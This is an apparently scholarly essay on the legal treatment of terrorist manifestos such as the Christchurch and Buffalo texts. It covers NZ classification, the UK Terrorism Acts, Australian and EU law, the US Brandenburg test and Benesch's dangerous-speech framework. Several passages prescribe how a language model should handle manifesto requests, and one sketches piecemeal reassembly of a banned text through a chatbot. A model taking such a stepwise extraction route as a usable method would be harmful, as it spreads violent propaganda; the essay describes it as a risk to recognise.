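In NPR's *Parts of the Buffalo shooter's alleged screed were copied from other sources* (2022), the terrorism researcher Matt Kriner described the copying as passing ideas "from one violent actor to another" and did not want to call it plagiarism. He was more interested in how closely the text matched earlier justifications of violence, which also matters more to a censor than originality. The Office needed a new decision for the Buffalo manifesto, even though it contained nearly two-thirds of the Christchurch text.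 But the copied passages still justified murder, and changing the intended victims did not make the passages safer.

A lawful text can contain the same words as a banned one. The ADL's article sets passages from the two manifestos side by side to show readers what the attacker copied, without giving them a manifesto to follow.

### Short extracts

An extract can count as a publication in its own right. The Classification Office's *Classification Legislation* defines a film to include any part of one, and the Act's broad definition of a publication can cover a single paragraph of text. The censor can therefore find a clip or paragraph lawful even though the whole work is not.

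The Classification Office's clearest statement about extracts concerns video. *Buffalo mass shooting livestream and ‘manifesto’ permanently banned* (2022) explains that a ban on the full video does not automatically extend to every image or short extract, though extracts that show violence, injury or death, or that promote terrorism, may still be illegal. At first, only two and a half minutes of the Buffalo livestream were easy to find. This clip showed the attacker in his car and stopped at the first gunshot. The Office's meeting notes record an initial view that the clip would probably be lawful in isolation, but that a version of about seven minutes that included the killings would probably not be.

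There is less guidance on text. When Shanks banned the Christchurch manifesto, he said in a statement published in Scoop's *Censor* (2019) that using excerpts in media reports "may not in itself amount to a breach" of the Act. This wording left open the possibility that quoting the manifesto could be a breach. He added that journalists should consider the ethics of quoting a man who had counted on media coverage to spread his message.

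A word limit would not be much better, though. One sentence calling for murder can promote violence if someone prints it alone on a poster, and a historian may need several paragraphs to show how an attacker misused population statistics. The content of the extract and what the writer does with it matter more than its length. In the Buffalo ruling, the Office quotes the attacker on his motives and on the influence of Christchurch, but replaces the Christchurch attacker's name with a description in brackets. It describes the section on weapons without giving usable detail.

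### Who can have the whole text

People who need the complete manifesto can apply for an exemption under section 44 of the New Zealand Act. The Office can exempt a person or a limited class of people for educational, professional, scientific, literary, artistic or technical purposes. It must first consider the same matters it weighs in a classification, and it can set conditions and a time limit. If it intends to refuse, it must show the applicant the information it is relying on and allow a written reply. In a prosecution, the defendant must prove that the exemption existed and that they kept to its terms.

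The Classification Office's *Applying for an exemption to access a restricted publication* lists a fee of NZ$102.20, which the Office keeps even if it refuses the application. Applicants must explain why they want the exemption and can also describe how they will limit the harm that led to the restriction.

Between January 2017 and early February 2022, the Classification Office granted 63 applications and declined two, according to a list from the Office. Of the 63, 47 covered the Christchurch manifesto, more than half of them for academic research. Others went to news organisations, a blogger, documentary makers, lawyers and authors. Most of the other 16 had nothing to do with terrorism, and several let schools show students films such as *Fight Club*. The figures don't include people who never applied because of the fee or the paperwork.

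Under the usual conditions, the holder of the manifesto had to keep it on a password-protected device, often in a locked drawer, make no other copies, show it to nobody outside a named group and delete it after a year. The Office did not forbid quotation, but one researcher had to keep notes and quotations in a password-protected folder, and at one news organisation two senior managers had to approve any reference to the document.

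These conditions would often apply to chatbots, though they were not written with them in mind. A researcher who pasted the manifesto into an online chatbot would be sending a copy to another company's computers, which most of these exemptions appear to rule out. The Office did let one researcher keep the text in a password-protected online account, so it might allow chatbot use if someone asked in advance.

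In both the Christchurch and Oslo rulings, the Classification Office considered a special classification that would have let researchers, analysts and journalists access the text without applying individually. It thought this would have been inconsistent with its bans on similar terrorist material, and that it could create uncertainty and make the ban less effective.

The argument from consistency is weak, because the Office could have been too strict with the earlier material. Uncertainty about who counts as a journalist is a better reason. Under a classification for journalists, anyone with a blog could download the manifesto and argue afterwards about whether they were a journalist. Section 44 settles that question before the person has the text. The drawback is that a government body decides who has a good enough reason to read a political document, though its record so far suggests that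 it rarely refuses.

A model is in a much worse position to make that decision. Unless the company has vetted the user in advance, the model has only the user's word that they are a researcher, and it can't require a locked drawer or check that the user has deleted the file. It can accept that claim when the request is for an analysis that would be harmless in anyone's hands, but it shouldn't provide a whole manifesto because of it.

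### Quoting, summarising, translating and reassembling

If a student asks for help analysing how the Christchurch attacker portrayed immigrants as an army, a model can quote a line that shows it. The quotation should be accurate, attributed and no longer than the point requires, and it should almost never come from a passage on targets or methods. If someone asks for the twenty most stirring lines with no analysis, the result would be a pamphlet of the attacker's best propaganda, even though each line might be acceptable in an essay.

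Summaries are mostly safe if they treat targets and methods as the Office did in its Christchurch ruling. Peterka-Benton and Benton are similarly careful with the practical pages of the Buffalo manifesto, comparing them to a manual without repeating the advice. If a model condensed those pages into a checklist, the summary would be more dangerous than the original because readers would not have to search for the advice.

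A model should decline to translate a banned manifesto in full. It is unclear whether a translation counts as "identical in content" with the original, but a censor examining it as a new work would find the same justifications and calls to kill, now available to people who couldn't read the original. Courts and scholars sometimes need complete translations, but they can use a translator who works under an exemption or other legal authority. A public chatbot cannot confirm that a user has either. The model can still translate a sentence for an analysis or explain a chapter's argument in another language.

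Reassembly is the easiest of the four to miss, because every step can look like a lawful quotation. A user might paste in extracts from news reports, ask the model to put them in order, then ask it to fill in the missing passages from memory. The last request may be for only one paragraph, but it leaves the user with a manifesto. The Office tolerates short extracts, but the finished text would be a publication of its own, and the censor would judge it as a whole. The model should therefore consider what the requests add up to, as far as it can tell, and stop before the text is complete. The same applies to combining passages from several manifestos into a new one, which is roughly how the Buffalo attacker wrote his reasons for killing.

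A model can identify a fragment of a manifesto without supplying the rest. If a moderator finds an anonymous post and wants to know whether it comes from the Oslo or the Christchurch manifesto, the model can name the source and point out what the poster changed.

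## Encouraging terrorism and supplying useful information

The manifestos that New Zealand has banned encourage readers to kill and also help them do it, for example with Breivik's tactical advice and the Buffalo attacker's pages on weapons. The Classification Office usually weighed both the encouragement and the practical help under its test of promotion, so its rulings give less guidance on a text that contains only one, such as a poem that praises a bomber without giving instructions, or a bomb recipe with no political content.

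UK law has separate offences for encouraging terrorism, under section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, and for handling information that would help a terrorist, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Section 2 of the 2006 Act covers passing on a text that encourages terrorism or helps someone commit it. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors charge a person, and a jury decides whether what that person wrote, kept or shared was criminal. No official examines books and registers the banned ones, as happens under a classification regime.

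All three depend on the definition of terrorism in the 2000 Act. In most cases, terrorism means using or threatening serious violence, serious damage to property or certain other dangerous acts to influence a government or intimidate the public, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The definition covers action against any government in the world, including a dictatorship.

### Information useful to a terrorist

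Section 58 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. That wording, read literally, would cover a train timetable. Since 2019 the section has also covered viewing such information online. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant sympathised with terrorists or planned to attack anyone.

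The courts have read section 58 narrowly. In *R v K* (2008), the defendant argued that the section was too vague for people to know what it prohibited. The Court of Appeal held that it covers a document only if the document is likely to give practical assistance to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. It does not cover a document that simply encourages terrorism, such as a sermon on the duty to fight, however violent the language.

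In *R v G and R v J* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the information must by its very nature be designed to provide practical assistance to a terrorist. A timetable or street atlas might help a bomber plan an attack, but ordinary people use them every day, and Parliament cannot have meant to make all of those people justify owning one. Information about where to get explosives does meet the test, even though a bank robber might want it too.

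The Lords were stricter about excuses. A defendant with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty, and the judges in *R v K* had suggested that any purpose other than helping terrorists would qualify. G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, had collected material on explosives and a map of an army reserve centre, and said he had done it to provoke the prison staff. The Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse even if true, because an excuse must be objectively reasonable. This is harsh on someone like G, who may never have intended to hurt anyone, but it follows from an offence that does not require a terrorist purpose.

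*R v Brown* (2011) shows that ideology matters little under section 58. Terence Brown sold CDs of files he had gathered from the internet, including instructions for making explosives, and his motive was money. A jury convicted him under section 58 and under section 2 of the 2006 Act. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, rejecting his argument that freedom of expression gave him a reasonable excuse. The convictions stood even though the files were already online. Brown had made them easier to obtain by finding them, sorting them and putting them on a disc.

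A language model can do the same work in seconds, so "it's all on the internet anyway" is a poor reason for it to write a bomb manual. But as the street atlas example shows, a model shouldn't refuse too much. It can explain how a railway network is laid out or why some chemicals must not be stored together, because huge numbers of people need to know such things.

Journalists and academics have more protection than Brown did. In 2019 Parliament amended section 58 to specify that journalism and academic research are reasonable excuses. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence of such an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In 2008, before the change, Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at the University of Nottingham, downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research. Police arrested him, held him for several days and released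 him without charge. They later paid him £20,000 in compensation. Under the amended law, police may still detain a researcher for questioning.

### Encouragement and glorification

Propaganda that section 58 does not cover can fall under section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*. The Act's explanatory notes trace the offence to a Council of Europe treaty that requires countries to outlaw "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence".

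Under section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant published a statement to members of the public, or caused someone else to do so. It must also prove that a reasonable person would be likely to understand the statement as directly or indirectly encouraging some of those people to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism, and that the defendant intended that effect or was reckless about it. It does not have to prove that the statement encouraged anyone. An unsent draft, which New Zealand law treats as a publication, is outside section 1 because its author has not published it.

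Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism, but only if members of the public could reasonably infer that they should copy the conduct "in existing circumstances". During the bill's passage, the House of Lords repeatedly voted to remove the reference to glorification, and the Commons put it back.

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer outside government, reports to Parliament on how terrorism laws work. The Reviewer's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives two examples of statements that would count as encouraging terrorism. In one, a speaker tells a mosque congregation that fighting with the sword is compulsory. In the other, someone circulates a picture of the Christchurch attacker online and calls him a "hero".

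The second example contains no instruction or explicit request, so any encouragement depends entirely on what readers would infer. The Act requires a court to consider the whole statement and how and where the defendant published it. On a white supremacist channel, readers would probably take "hero" as a suggestion to follow the killer. In a museum display about online extremism, the same picture and caption would show visitors what such channels contain.

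The phrase "in existing circumstances" also excludes much writing about history from the offence. In *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), the Reviewer noted that the legal definition of terrorism covers Nelson Mandela and William Wallace, the medieval Scottish rebel, and rejected a ban on all reference to terrorists. A biographer can call Wallace a hero because nobody would conclude that Scots should take up arms today. Mandela is a slightly harder case because he supported sabotage within living memory, but praising his campaign against apartheid does not normally encourage anyone to commit sabotage now.

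Single words can be even harder to judge. In 2023 London's Metropolitan Police decided, after consulting prosecutors, that a chant of "jihad" at a protest was not an offence because the word has several meanings. According to AOL's *‘Jihad’ chants can be prosecuted as encouraging terrorism under counter terror legislation*, Hall thought that leading such a chant might well count as encouraging terrorism, especially if terrorists had already carried out attacks for the same cause. Both views are defensible, which is a problem when the offence carries up to 15 years in prison.

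Police also took no action against a London-born preacher who had mourned members of Hezbollah, a banned organisation, and called its dead leader one of the world's "greatest freedom fighters". Prinsley (2026) reported in *‘Support for terrorism going unpunished’ shadow justice secretary warns* that specialist officers assessed the material and found that it broke no law. They did not publish their reasons, so one can only guess that they thought the preacher had expressed grief and admiration without telling anyone to do anything. Opposition politicians saw the decision as a failure to enforce the law.

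By contrast, a Manchester man posted material supporting Islamic State and also urged other users to join a terrorist group. He received three and a half years in prison in September 2026 for encouraging terrorism, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for encouragement of terrorism in Manchester* (2026). He had been convicted of the same offence before.

People who repeat a statement without agreeing with it have a defence if the prosecution proves only recklessness. They must show that the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation knew of no reported case in which the defence had arisen. Prosecutors may rarely charge people who are obviously quoting, but the lack of cases leaves editors with no ruling to rely on.

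### Terrorist publications

Section 2 covers people who distribute, sell, lend or electronically transmit a "terrorist publication", and people who keep one in order to do so. Like section 1, it requires intention or recklessness. A text can become a terrorist publication on either of two grounds:

- A reasonable person would be likely to understand something in it as encouraging terrorism among the people who may receive it.
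- Something in it is likely to be useful to terrorists, and some of those people are likely to understand that its main purpose is to be useful in that way.

The second ground depends on why readers think they were given a text, as well as on whether the text is useful. A chemistry textbook could help a bomb-maker, but students do not think that their lecturer assigned it for that purpose. If someone posts one chapter in a chat group for would-be attackers and recommends it for their plans, the members will understand that it is there to help them. The Act defines a terrorist publication "in relation to particular conduct", so posting the chapter in that group can be a crime even though assigning it to students is lawful.

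In New Zealand, by contrast, a ban applies to a work and every identical copy. The British approach gives scholars more freedom, since they can handle a text without waiting for an official exemption. It is also less predictable, because nobody can look up whether sharing a given text is legal.

In *R v Faraz* (2012), a jury convicted Ahmed Faraz, a Birmingham bookseller, of distributing Islamist books and videos under section 2. The prosecution had told the jury that convicted terrorists owned copies of the same material. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because jurors might have taken this as evidence that the material encouraged terrorism. Terrorists own many kinds of books, and some would have attacked without reading any of them. For the same reason, a model should not refuse to discuss a title merely because a murderer owned a copy.

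Penalties can be severe when the material is explicit. In September 2026 a court sentenced a man from Kent to eight years in prison for sharing Islamic State beheading videos (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos*, 2026). A jury had convicted him of disseminating terrorist publications and expressing support for a banned organisation. In November a London court sentenced a 20-year-old to four years for possessing and sharing Islamist material (Metropolitan Police, *Man sentenced for sharing and possessing Islamist terrorist material*, 2026).

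Section 2 also has a defence for people who clearly do not endorse the text, but it applies only to encouragement. Someone who passes on a bomb manual cannot use it, even if they made their disapproval clear. This limit makes sense because a critical introduction can change how readers understand a manifesto, but it does not make instructions any less useful.

### The unfinished review of section 1

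In 2026 the UK government commissioned an independent review of section 1, and Hall began it. The review has not published any conclusions. In early December the Reviewer was still using its web page, *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006*, to ask for comments.

Under the *Terms of Reference* (2026), the review must examine how prosecutors have used the offence since 2006 and whether arrests fail to lead to prosecutions, and if so why. It must also consider how the offence should work online and whether Parliament needs to change it. Hall left before finishing the review, and the former judge Rupert Jones replaced him on 23 November. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) did not mention what would happen to the review.

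Hall has publicly expressed personal views that are separate from the review's findings. In 2023, when ministers were considering tougher rules after the large protests about Gaza, Hall saw no need to amend the law on glorification. He was more worried by January 2026, a month after terrorists murdered Jews at Bondi Beach in Sydney. In *The Lessons of Bondi Beach* (2026), Hall argued that society was getting used to public calls for violence and that terrorist propaganda works. He still wanted terrorism law used sparingly, like a "surgeon's scalpel", and thought police should first enforce the existing law against stirring up racial hatred.

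*UK terror watchdog* (Lownie, 2026) reports that Hall told a festival audience in October that he was now "less tolerant of free speech" than many of them. This does not necessarily mean that he would have recommended a broader offence, because he had been just as worried in January, when his answer was to enforce other laws. In any case, Jones may see it differently.

There is a good argument for keeping the current wording, which requires that readers infer they should copy the violence, even though it makes some prosecutions harder. Without that requirement, the offence would cover many songs, memorials and national histories, and juries would have to decide which past wars people may celebrate.

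### Australia and the two jihadist books

Australia, like New Zealand, has a classification regime. Australian classifiers can refuse classification to a publication, which mainly prevents people from selling or importing it. In 2005 reporters found radical Islamic books on sale in Sydney. The Classification Board cleared the books, and the Attorney-General, Philip Ruddock, asked the separate Classification Review Board to review that decision.

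In July 2006 the Review Board refused classification to two books by Abdullah Azzam, *Defence of the Muslim Lands* and *Join the Caravan*. Azzam was a Palestinian cleric who recruited Arab volunteers to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s. In the books, he argues that Muslims have a personal religious duty to fight when non-Muslims occupy Muslim land. The Review Board found that the books promoted and incited terrorism, applying an existing rule against works that "promote, incite or instruct in matters of crime or violence".

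The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties challenged the decision in the Federal Court and lost in 2007. Meanwhile, the University of Melbourne had taken the books off its library shelves. Azzam's writing is basic reading for students of jihadism, so the ban made the subject harder to teach in a country anxious to understand it. The Review Board had a reasonable case that Azzam was calling on readers to fight. It is less clear that a call from the 1980s to join a war against the Soviet Union would have the same effect on Australians twenty years later, though some readers would apply it to newer wars.

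Ruddock wanted a more explicit rule, and in 2007 Parliament added section 9A to the national classification act. Censors must now refuse classification to any work that advocates a terrorist act. A work does this if it directly or indirectly urges people to commit such an act or gives instruction on how to do so. It also does this if it directly praises such an act and there is a risk that the praise might lead a person, regardless of age or any mental impairment, to commit one.

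The last part, on praise, is the most restrictive because Australian censors must consider how it might affect the most suggestible reader, whereas Section 1 in the UK depends on how a reasonable person would understand the statement. On its own, the Australian test could cover almost any admiring account of an armed struggle. Section 9A therefore exempts works that describe or depict a terrorist act if this could reasonably be considered merely part of public discussion or debate, or entertainment or satire.

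### The European Union's definition

The European Union's Regulation 2021/784 applies to websites that host other people's posts. Since June 2022, a national authority in any EU country has been able to order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. Terrorist content includes material that urges people to commit terrorist offences or join terrorist groups, and threats to commit such offences. Glorification counts if it advocates terrorist offences and so creates a danger that someone will commit one.

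The definition of terrorist content separately covers instructions on explosives, firearms, dangerous substances or other methods, if their purpose is to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence. It does not cover a mining company's blasting guide, although some of the guide's contents might be useful to a bomber.

The regulation also has the clearest exemption of any of these laws. Material disseminated to the public for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism, is not terrorist content. The exemption also covers "polemic or controversial views" expressed for those purposes in public debate. Officials must determine the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so calling a propaganda channel a research archive does not exempt it.

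Unlike the New Zealand exemption, this one does not require a historian to apply to a government office in advance. But someone must work out the true purpose under severe time pressure. A host that has an hour to comply will usually delete the material before disputing the order, and an official who has seen only a few pages could easily mistake an archive of extremist texts for an extremist library.

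### The American test

American law protects far more of this material. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a rally that the group might have to take revenge on the government. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

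Most writing does not meet the imminence requirement. A speaker can send an angry crowd towards a nearby building, but people usually read a manifesto alone, days or years after it was written. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected even a demonstrator who told a crowd that they would take the street later, because he had at worst advocated illegal action at some indefinite time.

The American rule protects political speech very well but is poorly suited to attackers who spend months reading online. Its supporters can answer that governments have long called their opponents inciters, and that no one can reliably identify the rare reader who will act. The first point seems strong, but the second is less persuasive for a text that names people to kill.

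American law has other ways to deal with practical help and threats. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers that a murderer followed. The publisher argued that *Brandenburg* protected it, but a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue. This was partly because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Congress later made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence, or to give it to someone the distributor knows is planning one. Publishing a bomb manual without such intent or knowledge may well be legal.

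Naming targets can also remove a text's legal protection. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled 6–5 that "wanted"-style posters naming doctors who performed abortions were true threats. The posters contained no open call to shoot anyone, but the doctors had good reason to read them as one because similar posters had preceded the murders of other doctors.

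### Four texts compared

The examples in the table below show the differences. The history explains a terrorist movement and quotes its leaders. The tract calls past attackers heroes but gives no instructions and does not explicitly ask for more attacks. The manual gives a working method for building a bomb and has no political content. The manifesto justifies murder, calls for more of it and names people and places to attack. Each example assumes that someone has put the text online for the public. The results are predictions, and a censor or jury reading the actual words could disagree.

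| Rule | Scholarly history | Tract praising attackers | Manual without ideology | Manifesto naming targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's 1993 Act | Lawful | Banned if the praise is likely to encourage violence | Uncertain, since the censor must find that it encourages crime | Banned |
| UK, section 58 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered without a reasonable excuse | Covered if the details would help an attacker |
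| UK, sections 1 and 2 | Lawful | Criminal if readers would infer that they should copy the attackers | Criminal if readers would see that it is meant mainly to help terrorists | Criminal |
| Australia, classification law | Allowed | Refused if the praise might lead someone to attack | Refused as instruction in crime | Refused |
| EU Regulation 2021/784 | Exempt | Removable if it advocates attacks and creates a danger of one | Removable if its purpose is to help terrorists | Removable |
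| US criminal law | Protected | Protected | Usually legal without criminal intent or knowledge | Mostly protected, but the list of targets may be a threat |

The entries for the UK offences in sections 1 and 2 assume that the publisher acted intentionally or recklessly.

The history is lawful under every rule, and the manifesto is likely to be unlawful almost everywhere outside the United States. The tract and the manual are the difficult cases. For the tract, most of the regimes apply some version of the same test, which is whether the praise would move a reader to act. For the manual, they differ on whether the danger lies in the information itself or in the purpose of the person who shares it. Section 58 comes closest to the first view, and American law to the second.

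A language model has good reason to follow section 58 on this point, because it can rarely check a user's purpose. It can decline to write working instructions without accusing anyone of extremism. It would still decline if the politics were removed from the request, but could answer once the usable detail was left out. For example, it can tell a user who asks why a particular bomb plot failed that the device was badly made and that the police had an informant, without explaining how to make a better one.

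The wording of the tract matters more than its facts. If a user asks for a tribute that presents a mass murderer as an example to follow, the model should decline, but it can offer to explain why his admirers call him a hero, using many of the same facts. Whether a machine can commit these offences is a separate question. Hall (2025) considered whether existing law is adequate for generative AI in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. But a person who knowingly publishes a model's tribute can't escape liability under section 1 merely because a machine wrote it.

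## Dangerous speech and hateful speech

Under most of the laws in the last section, a text that praises violence is unlawful only if it is likely to move readers to act. The statutes contain little guidance on how to judge that likelihood. In the Christchurch ruling, the Classification Office drew on the criteria of Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group.

In the early 2000s Benesch noticed that political leaders in different countries had used strikingly similar language in the months and years before mass violence. *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide* (Benesch, 2009) proposed a framework to help courts and early-warning efforts recognise such incitement. The Dangerous Speech Project has since turned these ideas into a general guide, *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*, which defines dangerous speech as any expression, including text and images, that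 can make its audience more likely to commit or condone violence against another group.

In the definition of dangerous speech, "violence" means physical harm. The definition includes condoning violence because even in a genocide only a small proportion of people do the killing, while many of their relatives, friends and teachers approve. It refers to risk because people kill for many reasons and often don't fully understand their own. Anyone who calls a text dangerous is therefore making "an educated guess" about its effect on other people.

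### The five elements

The guess involves five elements:

- **Message:** whether the content makes violence against another group seem acceptable or necessary.
- **Audience:** how receptive people are to such a message, for example because they are already afraid. The analyst considers the people most likely to act, even if they are a small minority.
- **Context:** the history and social conditions, such as earlier violence between the groups or laws that discriminate against one of them.
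- **Speaker:** how much influence the speaker has, whether from political office, fame, charisma or friendship.
- **Medium:** how many people the message reaches, how often they encounter it and how far they trust its source. Language matters too. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Swahili with their heads, but messages in their mother tongue with their hearts.

According to the Dangerous Speech Project, only two elements are always necessary for speech to be dangerous, an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience, so even an anonymous leaflet can qualify. Texts are judged on a spectrum from not dangerous at all to very dangerous, not by adding the elements into a score. A text can also prepare people for a worse one. At the trial of three Rwandan media figures, a witness said the radio station RTLM had spread petrol through the country "little by little"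 before the 1994 genocide, so that one day it could set everything alight.

The project calls the recurring features of such messages hallmarks, and the best known is dehumanisation. Propagandists compare people to vermin or disease so that their deaths seem unimportant or even useful. They can also make people seem superhuman, as Japanese propaganda did in the Second World War by portraying American and British leaders as demons.

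Another hallmark is the claim that the target group is about to attack. Dehumanisation can make killing seem acceptable, and this claim makes it seem like self-defence as well. Scholars call it "accusation in a mirror", a term from a propaganda manual that turned up in Butare, Rwanda, after the genocide. The manual's anonymous author advised propagandists to accuse their enemies of planning what their own side meant to do. In November 1992, 17 months before Hutu extremists began exterminating the Tutsi minority, the politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies, by whom he meant the Tutsi, wanted only to exterminate them.

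The other three hallmarks are claims that outsiders are contaminating a group or its culture, that they threaten the group's women and girls, and that some of its members are traitors. A message about traitors might not mention the target group.

No hallmark by itself makes a message dangerous. The project's examples of hallmarks include a *Daily Mail* headline about a "tidal wave" of migrants and Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán's description of refugees as a Trojan horse. A language model that declined to write anything containing a hallmark would have to refuse a good deal of mainstream political speech.

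### Hate without danger, and danger without hate

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, whether or not it makes violence more likely. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that ordinary hate speech occurs daily throughout the world and is rarely accompanied by violence. One reason is that many listeners reject it. George Washington University's *Countering Hate Speech* (2021) points out that moral, political and legal inhibitions can prevent violence even when hate speech does increase hatred.

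Dangerous speech does most of its harm indirectly, by changing what its audience is prepared to do or accept. A man who shouts racist abuse at a passenger on a bus hurts the passenger directly, but if everyone else on board is disgusted, he hasn't persuaded anyone to attack people like the passenger.

Dangerous speech can raise the risk of violence without containing a slur. In 2017 a video that seemed to show a child being kidnapped spread across India on WhatsApp. A Pakistani charity had staged the kidnapping for a film to raise awareness of child abduction. Someone had cut the ending, in which the child comes back safely, and added a false accusation against people in India. As rumours of this kind circulated, mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018, by the Dangerous Speech Project's count. Many people who share such messages are frightened and don't want to start violence.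 The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives a similar example, a false rumour that a rival group is planning an attack.

A chatbot that checked only for insults would miss some of the worst requests. A user might ask for a short, polite message warning parents that men from a nearby refugee hostel plan to abduct girls from the local school. The model cannot check the claim, and the message could start a riot if the claim is false. But some warnings are true, and people need them. The model could suggest calling the police, or write a notice limited to what the police have confirmed, without blaming everyone in the hostel.

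### The Rabat threshold

Benesch's five elements leave out intent, which is central to the UN's Rabat Plan of Action. The plan concerns Article 20 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which requires countries to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts adopted the plan in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, after a series of UN workshops. They worried that governments were failing to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws to persecute minorities.

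OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the plan and its six-part threshold for treating speech as a crime:

- **Context:** the social and political situation when the person spoke.
- **Speaker:** the person's standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the speech was, and what style and arguments the speaker used.
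- **Extent:** how public and frequent the speech was, how many people it reached and whether they had the means to act on it.
- **Likelihood of harm:** a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group. The link must be fairly direct, though nobody need have acted.

United Nations guidance to its field staff says that speech is a crime only if it meets all six parts of the Rabat test, which experts designed to decide when a state can punish someone. Benesch's framework requires only two of its five elements because she wanted to know when people should start to worry. Someone who passes on a false rumour out of fear may be spreading dangerous speech, but would not be guilty of a crime under the Rabat test.

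The Rabat plan also covers fewer kinds of victims. Article 20 applies to national, racial and religious hatred, so a manifesto calling for the murder of women or journalists would fall outside it. Benesch's framework can apply to any group whose identity matters to the audience.

New Zealand's law is closer to Benesch's approach on intent, since *Moonen* directs the censor to consider a publication's effect. The Rabat plan is still a useful check on a censor because it separates criminal speech from speech that justifies only civil or administrative sanctions, and from speech that is merely intolerant and deserves no sanction.

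### The criteria in the Christchurch ruling

The Classification Office used Benesch's five criteria when it considered the dominant effect of the Christchurch manifesto. It listed them and concluded in a single sentence that the manifesto's content and context fitted all five. The relevant findings are elsewhere in the ruling.

| Criterion | Findings elsewhere in the ruling |
|---|---|
| Influential speaker | The attack gave the text authority with its intended readers |
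| Susceptible audience | The writer aimed at sympathisers who would recognise his memes and slogans |
| Context that primes groups for violence | White extremists had chanted about replacement at Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, and earlier killers had used one of the manifesto's slogans |
| Medium with reach among those readers | He chose forums and file formats that made the text easy to find, download and share |
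| Message that makes violence look like self-defence | He called non-white residents "invaders" and their children future enemies |

The evidence on message, audience and medium is strong. The evidence on context is weaker because it concerns an international extremist movement and includes little about relations between groups in New Zealand. This weakness would not have changed the result, since the framework does not require all five elements. The finding on the speaker is more unusual because the writer became influential only by committing the murders, and the text urged others to do the same.

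The wartime propaganda about demons helps explain how the Office could call the manifesto dehumanising without finding that it portrayed anyone as inferior. The word "invader" frightens sympathetic readers more than an insult would, even though it is not a slur.

Benesch's Dangerous Speech Project, however, does not want dangerous speech to become a crime. It prefers education and counterspeech, meaning direct replies to harmful messages. Its best example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in an extremist American church and changed her beliefs mainly through long conversations with critics on Twitter. The Office used the project's framework to assess the danger, but the basis for the ban was New Zealand's statute. People need to understand a manifesto's arguments to reply to it, so a model that refused to discuss them would hinder counterspeech.

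### Can the framework predict violence?

The most serious criticism of the framework comes from Richard Wilson, a professor of law and anthropology at the University of Connecticut. In *Inciting Genocide with Words* (2015), he examined an earlier version, which Benesch had designed mainly for prosecutors in genocide cases, and found it "predictive without actually being testable". That version did not weight the factors or specify how probable violence had to be. An analyst could answer anything from "a little bit" to "a lot", but had no rule for deciding that a speech was not incitement at all.

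Wilson also questioned the evidence from Rwanda, where international judges had blamed radio for much of the killing. The political scientist Scott Straus found that only a tenth of the population owned a radio in 1994, that the first killings did not match the areas with radio coverage, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the victims were dead. None of the roughly 200 perpetrators he interviewed gave radio as the main reason for taking part. Pressure from male neighbours and relatives had mattered more. But the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts, which would mean roughly 50,000 murders. Wilson concluded that the evidence was mixed.

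The current guide partly answers Wilson's complaint about a missing "not at all", because its spectrum now starts at "not dangerous". A text belongs there if its message is not inflammatory or its audience is not susceptible. The guide still has no weights or probabilities, so two careful analysts could disagree and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Benesch replies differently in *Dangerous speech* (2023), arguing that hateful language works gradually, through repetition. If so, a killer could honestly say that his neighbours persuaded him, even though years of propaganda had influenced them all. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any interview would be consistent with it.

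*Incitement to Violence Is Rarely Explicit*, in Mississippi Free Press, also defends the framework by comparing its hallmarks to smoking, which raises the risk of cancer without guaranteeing it. The comparison makes the framework seem better supported than it is, because doctors can count cancers among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody has comparable figures for people who read texts with and without the hallmarks.

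The more modest claim that hostile language changes attitudes has better support. The lawyer Michael Karnavas quotes a passage from Wilson's later book, *Incitement on Trial*. In it, Wilson still sees little evidence that such speech directly causes violence, but reports extensive evidence that denigrating speech conditions listeners, often without their noticing. Brookings' *How hateful rhetoric connects to real-world violence* cites a study in which hate speech by politicians increased polarisation, which in turn made domestic terrorism more likely. These findings concern the general climate, so a censor could not use them to predict what one manifesto will do.

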